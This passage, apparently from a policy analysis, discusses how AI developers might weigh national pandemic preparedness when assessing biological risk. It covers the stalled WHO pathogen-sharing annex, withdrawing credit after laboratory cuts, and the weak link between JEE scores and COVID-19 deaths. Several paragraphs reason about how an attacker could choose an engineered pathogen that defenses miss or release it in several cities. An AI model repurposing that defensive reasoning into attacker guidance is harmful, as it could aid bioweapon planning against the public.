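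The annex is still unfinished after talks in July 2026 ended without consensus. According to the Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, the main dispute is that developed countries want to let users obtain genetic sequences anonymously, while developing countries fear sharing their data with no guarantee of getting the vaccines. Countries need a finished annex before they can consider signing and ratifying the agreement. In November they reaffirmed their aim of completing it for the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Until countries ratify the agreement, a developer can't count it as a defense, and even a ratified treaty would be a promise to share samples, with no measured effect on deaths.

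### How quickly to withdraw credit after a cut

Governments can cut a health program much faster than anyone updates a preparedness score. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a government closes the laboratories that would have found the virus, and doctors discover it three weeks later. The toll rises eightfold, from 16,000 deaths to about 130,000. The country is exposed to this larger toll from the day the laboratories close.

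A credit that expires after twelve months could then be wrong for most of a year. Relying on the index would be worse, because the 2026 Africa scores measure progress since 2021. An African country could have lost and rebuilt a program in that time without any change in its score.

Different parts of preparedness decline at different speeds. A stockpile of masks remains useful until the masks expire or are used, whereas a laboratory network stops working when its staff leave. A developer could reduce credit for the stockpile gradually, but should withdraw credit for the laboratories when a government announces a cut, so that the developer has time to add safeguards before the cut takes effect. Such cuts are easier to notice than a DNA supplier's decision to stop screening, because governments usually publish their budgets. Restoring the credit should take longer than removing it, since a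 government that reverses a cut still has to hire and train people.

### Preparedness against engineered agents

Preparedness may save many lives in an engineered pandemic, even though preparedness scores predict outcomes poorly. Researchers compared countries with one another, but a developer needs to compare an outbreak with a response to the same outbreak without one. The United States did worse than 40 other high-income countries, but it might have done far worse without its laboratories and hospitals.

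Comparing countries can also miss the benefits of preparedness that crosses borders. If one country develops a vaccine and shares it, the vaccine saves lives in other countries too, including those with low scores. It could save millions of people without producing any correlation between national scores and national deaths.

*Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* found that JEE scores had limited value in predicting COVID-19 deaths across 96 countries, but that higher scores were associated with better outcomes for other infectious diseases. Good laboratories and clinics may therefore work well against diseases that doctors already know how to treat, but this is less reassuring about a new pathogen.

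The response to an engineered agent could be better or worse than the response to COVID-19. A virus that killed a third of the people it infected would probably frighten people into staying at home, so low trust in government might matter less. But nurses and delivery drivers might stay at home too. An attacker can also choose a pathogen that existing vaccines don't protect against, or release it in several cities at once.

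Attackers can adapt to some defenses more easily than to others. If a government publishes which vaccines it keeps in stock, an attacker can pick a different disease. Respirators and air filters work against nearly any pathogen that spreads through the air, so knowing about them helps an attacker much less. A developer could therefore justify giving more credit to a tested supply of respirators than to a stockpile of vaccines against known diseases, but it would still have to show how many people would have and wear a respirator in the first weeks of an outbreak.
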